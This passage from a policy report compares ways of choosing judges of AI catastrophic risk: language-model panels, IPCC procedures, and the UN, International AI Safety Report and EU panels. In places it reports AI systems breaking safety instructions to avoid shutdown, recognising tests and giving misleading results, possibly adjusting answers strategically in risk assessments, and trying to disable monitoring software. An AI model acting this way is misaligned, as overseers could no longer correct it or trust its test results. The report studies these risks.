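Murray and several co-authors work at SaferAI and helped develop one of the two methods the report compares. The report nonetheless openly acknowledges the main weakness of both methods. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but AI has caused no comparable catastrophe against which to check these models.

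### Language models as stand-in experts

Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate the effect of AI on all nine kinds of attack while answering as five invented security specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human estimates sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model's did.

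The model also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI. In two of the nine scenarios, total risk fell when attackers gained access to AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to how it reported uncertainty. Its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, so they excluded the worst outcomes and lowered the average.

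Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They had panels of language models predict how well an AI agent had done on three hacking benchmarks, given the results of other agents. For the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other agents' scores. The panels did well, but the task mostly required them to fill a gap between known results. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the agent being predicted was better than every agent the panel had seen, a situation that judges of frontier AI face constantly.

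Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the ransomware study with the two models. The table shows the panels' median estimates for attackers with the most capable AI in the study. The last column multiplies the medians, so it is only a rough guide.

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
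| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Switching from one language model to the other multiplies the estimated number of attacks by almost 19. Changing the invented specialist that the model plays has a much smaller effect. In the first round, estimates from different specialists played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panels saw a summary of their answers, the gap between specialists fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one judge than to five. Two groups of human experts in an earlier study of AI-assisted malware also disagreed, with estimates 16.6 points apart on average.

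One question in the ransomware study shows how group discussion can make an answer worse. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts took the question to be about the size of a payment when one occurs. Four of the five members of each language-model panel instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The fifth Claude persona started at $575,000 but lowered its estimate to $275,000 after noting that it was an outlier. The fifth GPT persona kept its answer and wrote that the others had probably read the question differently.

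The researchers found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. When they clarified the wording and ran the question again, all ten first-round answers for the least capable AI came within 6% of $550,000. A human panel would have been much harder to reconvene. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, whereas GPT-5.1 completed the whole ransomware study in about 11 minutes for $11. At that price, organisers can try several wordings and models before taking up any human expert's time.

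### Test questions for an unprecedented harm

Organisers can test judges on the separate steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe, since they can't test them on past ones. For example, they can ask how many of 50 people with no training in biology will complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help, and how many without it. They can also ask in how many of 1,000 trials a new model will try to disable the software that monitors it. A laboratory can measure the answers and keep them secret until the experts have replied. Murray and colleagues hope to do something similar by publishing predictions before experiments that compare attackers with and without AI.

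They also tried a check that takes less work. Before sending a cybersecurity expert 12 baseline probabilities to review, they falsified three of them and their supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. A test of one reviewer is weak evidence, but organisers could easily plant errors for more reviewers, as long as they also count how often each reviewer rejects a sound figure.

In the Fable dispute, officials could have shown candidate reviewers a set of older bypasses and asked how many software flaws weaker models would find with each. Reviewers who answered accurately would have earned some trust in their judgment of the new bypass, because the disputed question closely resembled the test questions.

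The chance of human extinction by 2100 is much harder to handle this way. Extinction is a single yes-or-no event, so there are no intervals for the truth to fall into, and organisers would have to assume that skill at estimating quantities carries over. The 2022 tournament gives little support for that assumption, since people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their long-range estimates. For the same reason, weighting by such a test might hardly change the average, though it could still remove people on either side who are badly overconfident about the steps.

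Whoever writes the test can also influence who passes it. In the tournament, experts beat superforecasters on AI benchmarks but lost to them on climate technology. An organiser who wanted a panel worried about AI could fill the test with questions about AI benchmarks. This would be harder if each camp wrote half the questions and the list were fixed before anyone knew the answers.

### A judge made by the company under review

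A human expert may depend on an AI company for money or access, but a language model depends on its developer for everything it has learned, and the developer can change its judgement by retraining it. If regulators used Claude to assess Anthropic's models, or GPT to assess OpenAI's, the company under review would have built the judge. This is a new and unusually direct route to regulatory capture. A bias in one popular model could also affect hundreds of assessments at once.

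The models so far show no consistent bias in the developers' favour. On the same ransomware scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates of quantities than the human experts, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones. The two studies used different instructions, but a deliberate effort to play down the danger should have pushed both models the same way. Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem, since the models learn from much the same text and nobody can score their answers about catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues also warn that more capable systems may recognise when they are taking part in a risk assessment and adjust their answers strategically.

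Regulators can reduce the conflict of interest by excluding models from the company under review and comparing models from several other developers. Some conflict would remain, because rival companies also gain or lose from how strictly governments treat AI. Regulators could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and keep a fixed copy that the developer can't alter. Two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, matched the leading closed models in Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests, but both came out after the benchmarks, so their training data may include some of the answers.

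## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: how authors are chosen and how judgments held up

Two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate science for governments, and it now has 195 member states. Its experts write one text together, and governments then approve the summary. Structured elicitation instead keeps each expert's numbers separate until an analyst combines them. The IPCC has existed long enough for researchers to compare some of its early projections with what happened.

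### Nomination and selection

The panel publishes a full assessment every five to seven years in three main volumes, covering physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways of limiting climate change. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), governments and registered observer organisations, such as universities, nominate authors. The Bureau, a leadership group that the governments elect, then chooses the authors and can add people whom nobody nominated. Each team should include a range of scientific views, both sexes, newcomers and veterans, and normally at least two people from developing countries.

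In August 2025, IPCC leaders chose 664 authors and review editors for the current, seventh assessment, about 18% of the 3,771 nominees. Just over half come from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44% in the sixth, and 46% are women, up from 33%.

Much of the selection happens before the Bureau sees the nominations. Tandon (2025) explains in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* that scientists usually apply to a national office, often in the environment ministry or weather service, which forwards only some of the names. A government can therefore keep a scientist off its own list without consulting the Bureau.

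Half the authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% work there. Scientists have told Carbon Brief, the climate news site that published Tandon's analysis, that applying through a northern institution is often easier.

Authors also work unpaid, which favours people whose employers will give them the time. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the panel by a body representing national science academies, found that scientists from developing countries often lacked this support, had poor access to journals and had to work in English. Unpaid work probably also selects for people who think the subject is important, as surveys of AI risk may. The mix of disciplines is also uneven. Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk studied the literature behind the 2001 assessment and found that natural science dominated it and that economics dominated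 the social science.

### After Washington stopped nominating

In February 2025 the Trump administration pulled the US out of a panel meeting in China. The American Geophysical Union's web page *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* reports that the State Department has nominated nobody since then and has stopped paying for authors' travel. The US missed both of the panel's 2025 sessions, its first absences since 1988. In January 2026 the administration announced that it intended to withdraw from the panel.

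Ten American universities and research institutions with observer status formed an alliance in March 2025 and nominated about 280 scientists, or 7.5% of all nominees. Tandon counts 55 authors at US institutions, down from 74 in the previous assessment. The 55 make up about 8% of those selected, so the Bureau seems to have chosen American nominees at roughly the same rate as others. SEJ's *Despite Trump, US Scientists Continue Work on Key Global Climate Reports* gives a lower current figure of 46, compared with 210 in the fifth assessment. If these counts are roughly comparable, most of the decline came before 2025.

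The observer route therefore stopped one government from removing its country's scientists from the panel, but it did not replace everything that was lost. The federal ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, who is listed as retired from the end of April 2025. The alliance also screens candidates itself, and universities may prefer different people than a government would.

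### Confidence, likelihood and line-by-line approval

Authors write a first draft for expert reviewers and a second for experts and governments. The drafts of the 2007 assessment drew 90,000 comments. Review editors check that authors have dealt with the comments, but the authors decide what their chapters say.

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. Since 2010, "likely" has meant a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The two scales separate the probability of an event from the strength of the evidence for it, which a single percentage from a survey can't do.

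The IPCC's terms for uncertainty are easy to misuse. The InterAcademy Council found that the 2007 volume on impacts had attached "high confidence", then defined as an 8 in 10 chance of being right, to claims with little evidence behind them. Some were so vague that they were almost impossible to refute. Readers also misunderstand the terms. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people typically took "very likely" to mean well under 90%. The council recommended printing the probabilities beside the words.

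Governments accept the long chapters without discussing each line, but they must agree on every line of the summary for policymakers. Chapter authors take part to keep the summary consistent with the science. The procedures also allow changes to an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the summary.

### What governments change

In 2016 Katharine Mach and colleagues published the most thorough study of these edits. Government review and approval lengthened recent summaries by 17% to 53%. In the one summary they followed through every stage, the authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, largely to improve clarity and rigour. Changes at the meeting more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy. Several of the researchers had helped run one of the panel's working groups and so had some interest in a favourable result, but they also found that summaries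 shrank when governments could not agree on something politically sensitive.

Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 assessment, described a two-hour session in which governments accepted his section of the summary only after nearly three-quarters of its text was removed. Each country had objected to whatever made it uncomfortable. The full chapter survived. Governments therefore seem to influence the summaries more by removing material than by inserting false claims. That is less harmful than rewriting the science, but many officials read only the summary.

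Governments have more say before and after the writing than during it. They approve the outline of each volume. The scholarly chapter *Governmental Approval* describes oil-producing countries opposing terms such as "fossil fuel" to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

They also control the timetable and the budget. For almost three years they have argued over whether all three volumes should come out before the UN's next review of climate action, which ends in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and on limiting climate change after that review. Governments can have legitimate reasons for wanting a delay. China, for example, has warned that a rushed schedule could make it harder for developing countries to take part (Carbon Brief, *IPCC report timeline still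 undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*).

But long negotiations exclude poor countries as well. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (Varadhan, 2026) reports that the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa overran until many delegations from the least-developed countries and small island states had to leave. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had said that the volumes could be ready in time only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026. If he is right, the countries that wanted a delay have got one without any change to the scientific content.

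### The 2010 review and the conflict-of-interest policy

The InterAcademy Council reviewed the panel after two controversies. Someone had published private emails between climate scientists, and readers had found errors in the 2007 assessment, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The UN Secretary-General and the panel's own chair asked for the review, and one of the panel's two parent bodies signed the $950,000 contract for it. The twelve reviewers criticised the panel anyway. They judged its work successful overall, but found that it had no criteria for choosing authors and no policy on conflicts of interest.

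The panel adopted such a policy in 2011. The current version, IPCC (2024), distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias. Someone who could gain materially from an assessment's conclusions has a conflict, and must normally resolve it, for instance by selling shares or withdrawing from a discussion. A strong opinion alone counts as a bias, which the panel handles by putting people with other opinions on the same team.

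This distinction is sensible because a panel that excluded everyone with strong opinions would lose many of the people who know most. Enforcement is harder to judge because authors' disclosure forms are confidential, and the panel destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. The Bureau members who run each working group decide most cases, and appeals go to a committee made up mainly of the panel's own leaders. The panel must publish a conflict only when an author can't resolve it but is allowed to stay on because their contribution is unique.

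The current authors include an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco and five people from a Saudi petroleum research centre. People who work in the industry may know things about it that academics don't, and the panel says it has reviewed every author for conflicts of interest. But outsiders can't see what these authors disclosed or how the Bureau reached its decision.

### How the temperature and sea-level projections turned out

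In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. The 17 included projections from the panel's first four assessments. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the warming that followed. A projection can miss because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. After the researchers corrected for emissions and other outside influences, 14 were consistent.

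The panel's 1990 assessment projected too much warming. It projected about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C, and the world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade. Much of the error came from assuming that greenhouse gases would increase faster than they did.

This is a far better record than anyone can show for AI risk, but it mainly shows how well physical models performed. It is weaker evidence about whether the panel chose good judges, because a different group of authors would have had much the same models. Most of the panel's likelihood statements concern the causes of past changes or conditions late this century, so nobody can yet calculate a useful Brier score for them.

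The panel's sea-level projections were too low. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the sea had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the panel's central projection of 2.0. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues found a smaller gap over a longer period. The panel's projections from the mid-1990s implied about 8 centimetres of rise over the next 30 years, and satellites measured about 9. However, those projections had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by around 2 centimetres, so other errors must have partly cancelled this one out.

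### Erring on the side of least drama

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued that misses like these are systematic. Scientists value restraint, and a dramatic claim that turns out to be wrong damages a reputation more than a cautious one. Researchers therefore tend to err "on the side of least drama". Writing by consensus may strengthen this tendency, since the easiest way to settle an argument is to drop the disputed point.

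Their best example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. IPCC authors could not agree on how to estimate future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, so they left it out of the range. They said so in the text, but many readers saw only the range.

There are counterexamples to the argument made by Brysse and her colleagues. The 1990 temperature projection was too high, and the mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers was highly dramatic. Critics of the 2007 summary on impacts complained that it emphasised the harmful effects of climate change, and the InterAcademy Council traced the problem partly to authors ignoring the panel's guidance on uncertainty. In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that researchers too often presented a very high emissions scenario as "business as usual", which made the expected damage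 look worse. Brysse and her colleagues also relied on a handful of cases. Testing their argument properly would require counting overestimates and underestimates across all of the panel's projections.

A narrower version of the argument holds up better. The panel has erred in both directions on questions where scientists agree on a model, but a consensus text tends to leave out of its headline number the harms that scientists suspect are possible but can't model. Any panel judging catastrophic risk should worry about this, because most catastrophes are hard to model in the same way.

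### Two ways of staffing the sea-level question

Jonathan Bamber, who studies ice sheets, and Willy Aspinall, a specialist in elicitation, put the same question to experts in a different way. In a study published in 2019, they and colleagues, including Cooke and Oppenheimer, gathered 22 ice-sheet specialists in two groups, one in the US and one in Europe. Each expert gave estimates privately, and the researchers combined them using Cooke's performance weights. The table compares estimates of total sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions.

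| Source | Median | Middle two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | 0.74 m | 0.52 to 0.98 m |
| Elicitation, 2019 | 1.11 m | 0.79 to 1.74 m |
| IPCC, 2021 | 0.77 m | 0.63 to 1.01 m |

The elicitation also gave a 5% chance of more than 2.38 metres. Comparing that with the panel's 1.01 metres exaggerates the disagreement, because the panel called its range only "likely", which allows up to a one in three chance that the truth falls outside it. Still, the upper ends of the two middle two-thirds ranges differ by more than 70 centimetres.

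A little of this difference comes from the scenarios, since the elicitation assumed 5°C of warming and the panel's scenario centres on about 4.4°C. Much more comes from the choice of processes. The panel's headline range covers only processes that its authors understood with at least medium confidence, while the specialists could allow for poorly understood ones, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs in Antarctica. The researchers also asked the specialists how far rapid losses from Greenland and Antarctica would tend to occur together. Such a tendency makes extreme totals more likely.

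The way experts' judgments are combined also affects the result. Averaging their probability distributions keeps a worried minority's high estimates in the upper tail, while a committee that has to agree on one range may drop them. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed the answers from Bamber and Aspinall's earlier elicitation, published in 2013, with a method that gave less influence to outliers. The high-end estimate for the ice sheets fell from 84 to 53 centimetres.

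Nobody will know for decades which upper tail was better. The specialists answered in early 2018, two years after a prominent study had suggested that collapsing ice cliffs could help Antarctica to add more than a metre by 2100. A 2024 modelling study by Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues found such a collapse unlikely this century at Thwaites, the glacier that worries researchers most. The specialists may therefore have given too much weight to an alarming new idea, which is the opposite of the fault that Brysse and colleagues describe. (Oppenheimer worked on both that paper and the 2019 elicitation, so the two aren't fully independent.)

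In 2010 the InterAcademy Council advised the panel to use formal elicitation for key results where practical. In 2021 the panel kept its narrower headline range but, drawing partly on the elicitation, added with low confidence that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100. This seems the right way to use both groups, because engineers can plan a car park for the headline range and a coastal nuclear power station for the higher figure.

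### What carries over to AI

Several of the panel's rules would suit a body that judges AI risk, such as the one the UN has set up. Letting universities as well as governments nominate experts makes it harder for one country to keep its critics out. Distinguishing conflicts of interest from bias would also help. A safety researcher who expects disaster has a bias, which a panel can balance by adding a sceptic, while an engineer with shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest. Separate scales for likelihood and confidence would be useful too.

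The accuracy of the panel's temperature projections doesn't carry over to judgments of AI risk. Those projections did well because scientists share a physical account of how greenhouse gases warm the planet and can test it against decades of measurements. AI researchers have no comparable theory linking how a company trains a model to the chance that the model causes mass death. The ice sheet estimates are a closer parallel, and they varied a great deal with the choice of experts and the method of combining their answers.

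A cycle of five to seven years is also far too slow for AI, since a panel could easily publish findings about systems that nobody still used. Line-by-line approval would add delay and give a veto to the governments whose economies depend most on AI companies, much as oil-producing countries now have one at the IPCC.

The largest difference between climate and AI may be access to evidence. Public agencies run most of the satellites, weather stations and ocean buoys, and anyone can download the data. An oil company can lobby a government or employ an author, but it can't withhold the temperature record. AI companies hold the most capable models, their training records and many of the incident reports. The climate panel works mainly from published research, and an AI panel that did the same would depend heavily on what the companies chose to release.

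## Appointed panels on AI: the UN, the International AI Safety Report and the European Union

Three official bodies now assess the risks of advanced AI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in 2026. The British government set up the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the research, after a summit in 2023. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts helps the European Commission enforce the EU's AI Act, and it is the only one of the three that can set off a legal process against a company.

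| Body | Who appoints | Access to company evidence | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | What companies publish or choose to share | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | What companies publish or choose to share | None |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Can ask the Commission to demand information | An alert can lead to a formal assessment |

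### How the UN picked 40 people from 2,600

Governments created the UN panel in August 2025 by adopting the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Anyone could apply that autumn, and the UN's FAQ about the panel reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, screened the applications, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people.

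About 1.5% of applicants got a place, compared with 18% of nominees for the current climate assessment. So large a pool should include plenty of excellent people, but it also gives the selectors a lot of freedom. They could probably have found 40 well-qualified applicants who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, or 40 who think the idea is absurd. The published criteria cover expertise, discipline, gender, region and level of development, and give some weight to governments' nominations. They don't cover opinions about risk, whereas the climate panel's rules call for a range of scientific views on each team.

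In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The members' terms run until February 2029. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. An American envoy also complained that the selection had not been transparent, the Inquirer reports. The objection about overreach would apply to any UN panel on AI, however good its members. The complaint about transparency is fairer, because the UN has published its selection criteria but not how the three bodies applied them.

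Ukraine objected to one expert, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated, because of his links to Russian state institutions. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank that also develops AI. The Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject him alone.

Four other members work for American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. They may understand how companies build and test AI better than most academics do, but they also help judge an industry that pays them. The UN requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and lets them serve once they have disclosed it.

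### What the panel concluded about catastrophe

At their first meeting, in March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who co-leads LawZero, a nonprofit working on safer AI. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half.

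The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It described two main routes to such outcomes. In one, AI enables people with little expertise to do serious harm, for instance through hacking or biotechnology. In the other, people lose control of highly autonomous systems, which no existing method can reliably control.

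The evidence for the second route includes laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel added that leading systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and can then give misleading results. These findings are good evidence that safety tests are becoming less reliable, but weaker evidence of how often a system would try to escape control in ordinary use, or whether it would succeed.

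The panel was more cautious about biological weapons. It found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make and use dangerous biological agents, but that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the risk. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it did not assess autonomous weapons or some of the ways states might use AI to cause mass death.

The report doesn't define catastrophe or give a probability or date for one, so no outcome could show that the panel was badly calibrated. Both camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could accept that AI "may" cause a catastrophe, although one put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Climate scientists rate their confidence on a separate scale, but the panel doesn't, so readers can't tell whether "may" means a small risk backed by strong evidence or a large risk backed by weak evidence.

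Some coverage made the finding sound stronger. GDN Online reported a warning that nothing guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm, but that warning came from Bengio's own comments. The report makes the narrower claim that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

The report came out on the day Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models became available again. The United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General* records a journalist asking why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and that it would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He later said that the truth gets distorted when people mix it with their preferences, as he thought had happened to some extent in the climate panel's summaries.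 The scientists would therefore set out the evidence, and governments would decide what to do at a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

This is a sensible way to separate how likely harm is from how much risk is acceptable. But the panel did not follow it completely. Its report says that AI agents require action from institutions, and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. These are recommendations, even if many people would agree with them.

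### A consensus with few visible disagreements

The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements as well as consensus. It did this fairly well on the economy, presenting forecasts that range from less than 1% extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It presented no comparable range of opinion on loss of control, although experts disagree at least as much about that.

According to a disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus" and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this obscures disagreements that a scientific panel should make visible. They want the panel to explain how it decides that something is a consensus and how it treats minority views.

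At the launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", which can't be quite right if members are free to reject individual points. She also said that 40 scientists who have to agree don't drift towards the most alarming claim. If so, the text may understate what the more worried members believe, much as consensus writing may have led climate scientists to leave poorly understood harms out of their headline numbers. Alternatively, sceptical members may have let some claims through because they had so little time. Without a record of who disagreed about what, an outsider can't tell which happened.

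On the day of the vote, Britain urged the AI panel's members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those rules. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the founding resolution had left the matter open because governments could not agree on detailed rules. A plenary of member states sets such rules for the climate panel, but the AI panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work them out while also producing the report.

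### Do the priorities reflect the members?

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more prominence than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this mirrors the research of some prominent members. They object that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, but they don't question those members' integrity.

The complaint about method is fair, but the claim about emphasis is weaker. Only two of the report's eight main findings are chiefly about dangerous capabilities or the difficulty of testing and controlling AI. The other six cover topics such as the concentration of power, neglected languages, unequal access, disinformation and human rights. The word "catastrophic" appears twice. Someone who reads only the summary could still get a different impression, because it opens with rapid progress and displays the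 warning about catastrophe prominently.

The text does draw on members' own research, and not only on catastrophic risk. A page-long box on why fluent text can be false adapts an article co-written by one member, Bernhard Schölkopf. The passages on neglected languages repeatedly cite a paper co-written by another, Anna Korhonen. The panel also cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, for one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it.

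So the choice of members influenced the content. This is to be expected, since experts write about what they know and may have been chosen for that work. But a different 40 from the same pool of applicants would probably have written a noticeably different report.

### Money, employers and evidence of influence

The panel names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel does not state the amounts or conditions of the donations and has published no declarations of members' interests. They add that these omissions are not evidence of capture.

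One of these donors, the Omidyar Network, has a link to a company that the panel wrote about. It announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a *Guardian* disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. The size of the holding is not public. In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Byline Times* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

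To show influence, a critic would need evidence beyond a conflict of interest, such as a passage that changed after a donor complained or a pattern of treating one company more gently than the others. No such evidence is public.

The report's treatment of Anthropic is mixed. A two-page box on the hacking abilities of its Mythos model is flattering to the company's technology and relies largely on Anthropic's own announcements and a post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. But the panel also criticised developers for setting their own risk thresholds without outside verification, and cited Anthropic's policy as an example. A donor hoping to protect its shares is unlikely to have asked for that criticism.

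The panel's dependence on company evidence is much easier to show than any influence from donors. Its members warn that society knows only what developers choose to reveal. Yet, as Tucker and colleagues object, they rely on results from developers and organisations close to them without explaining how they correct for the source. Refusing donations from technology investors would not fix this. The panel would need its own access to the models, or at least access to testers the companies don't control.

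The critics also have ties, which they disclosed. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The outlet published an attack on a project with the same funder, so sharing a funder does not always prevent criticism.

The UN says the panel is independent because members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel for content, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. These rules protect the panel from direct orders but offer less protection against softer pressures, such as a member's hope of future funding or reluctance to criticise an employer.

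Publishing the declarations would let outsiders test for such pressures, as researchers have done by comparing medical advisers' votes with their financial ties. Tucker and colleagues favour itemised public declarations like those of the European Medicines Agency. They also want a standing committee that can exclude members from discussions, pooled funding that doesn't tie a donor to a particular report, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. The firewall is a sensitive issue because the UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke reports that governments did not want that office to run it.

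### The International AI Safety Report

At its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government asked Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Academics and other specialists write the text under Bengio's direction, with comments from senior advisers and a separate expert panel. For the first edition, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to that panel. These nominees could criticise drafts, but the writers had the final say, so governments could not strike out sentences as they can at the climate panel.

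This arrangement is quick and has produced a coherent text, but it depends heavily on the choice of chair. A single government chose Bengio, and its AI Security Institute helped to organise the writing. He is one of the best-known scientists in the field and has warned publicly about catastrophic risk for years. His view counts as a bias under the climate panel's definitions, not a conflict of interest, and the usual remedy is to add people who disagree. A more sceptical chair might have recruited different writers and given the dangers less space, even with the same nominees commenting on the drafts.

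Bengio has tried to keep his own opinions separate from the report, but audiences may not notice the difference. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) mixes the two in covering his presentation of the first edition, at which he warned that the race between technology companies could be harmful.

The first edition handled disagreement about loss of control better than the UN panel did. A passage quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* divides experts into those who find loss of control implausible, those who think it likely, and those who see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be severe. A minister can see from this that the experts are split, which a blended consensus would hide. The passage would be even more useful with numbers, because "modest" could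 mean 1% or 10%, and it doesn't show how many experts belong to each group.

### The EU panel and its "qualified alert"

The EU has much stricter rules about who can serve. The AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to have up-to-date expertise in AI and to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone while doing their main tasks, and each must publicly declare their interests. The Commission selects them, and its rules of March 2025 allow up to 60 experts on renewable two-year terms. It invited applications that summer.

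The four members of the UN panel who work for American technology companies would not qualify, and presumably neither would Neznamov. A rule this strict makes direct company influence less likely, but it also excludes many of the people with inside knowledge of the most capable models. The Commission can make up for some of that lost knowledge because, unlike the UN, it can compel companies to provide information. The Commission's panel can ask it to do so when members need the information for their work.

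The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. It can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for the most heavily regulated class. The process then runs as follows:

1. The panel sends the Commission's AI Office a reasoned alert that describes the relevant facts.
2. The Commission informs a board of representatives from the member states, and may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself.
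3. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It also has the power to restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal.
4. A developer that doesn't comply can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The standard of evidence rises at each stage. Suspicion is enough for an alert, but forcing a developer to reduce the risk takes much stronger evidence. This makes sense, since a mistaken alert wastes some staff time, while a mistaken withdrawal could cost a company billions. The approach also compares well with the American order against Fable and Mythos, in which the government restricted the models first and members of Congress had to ask for the technical evidence afterwards.

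However, the Commission appoints the panel and doesn't have to act on its alerts. A Commission that wanted to avoid a trade dispute with Washington could pick cautious experts or ignore an alert. Publishing each alert, with any trade secrets removed, would make ignoring it more embarrassing.

The Commission's power to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to judge whether the experts will warn the Commission when they should, or whether the Commission will heed their warnings.

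### The Oxford proposal

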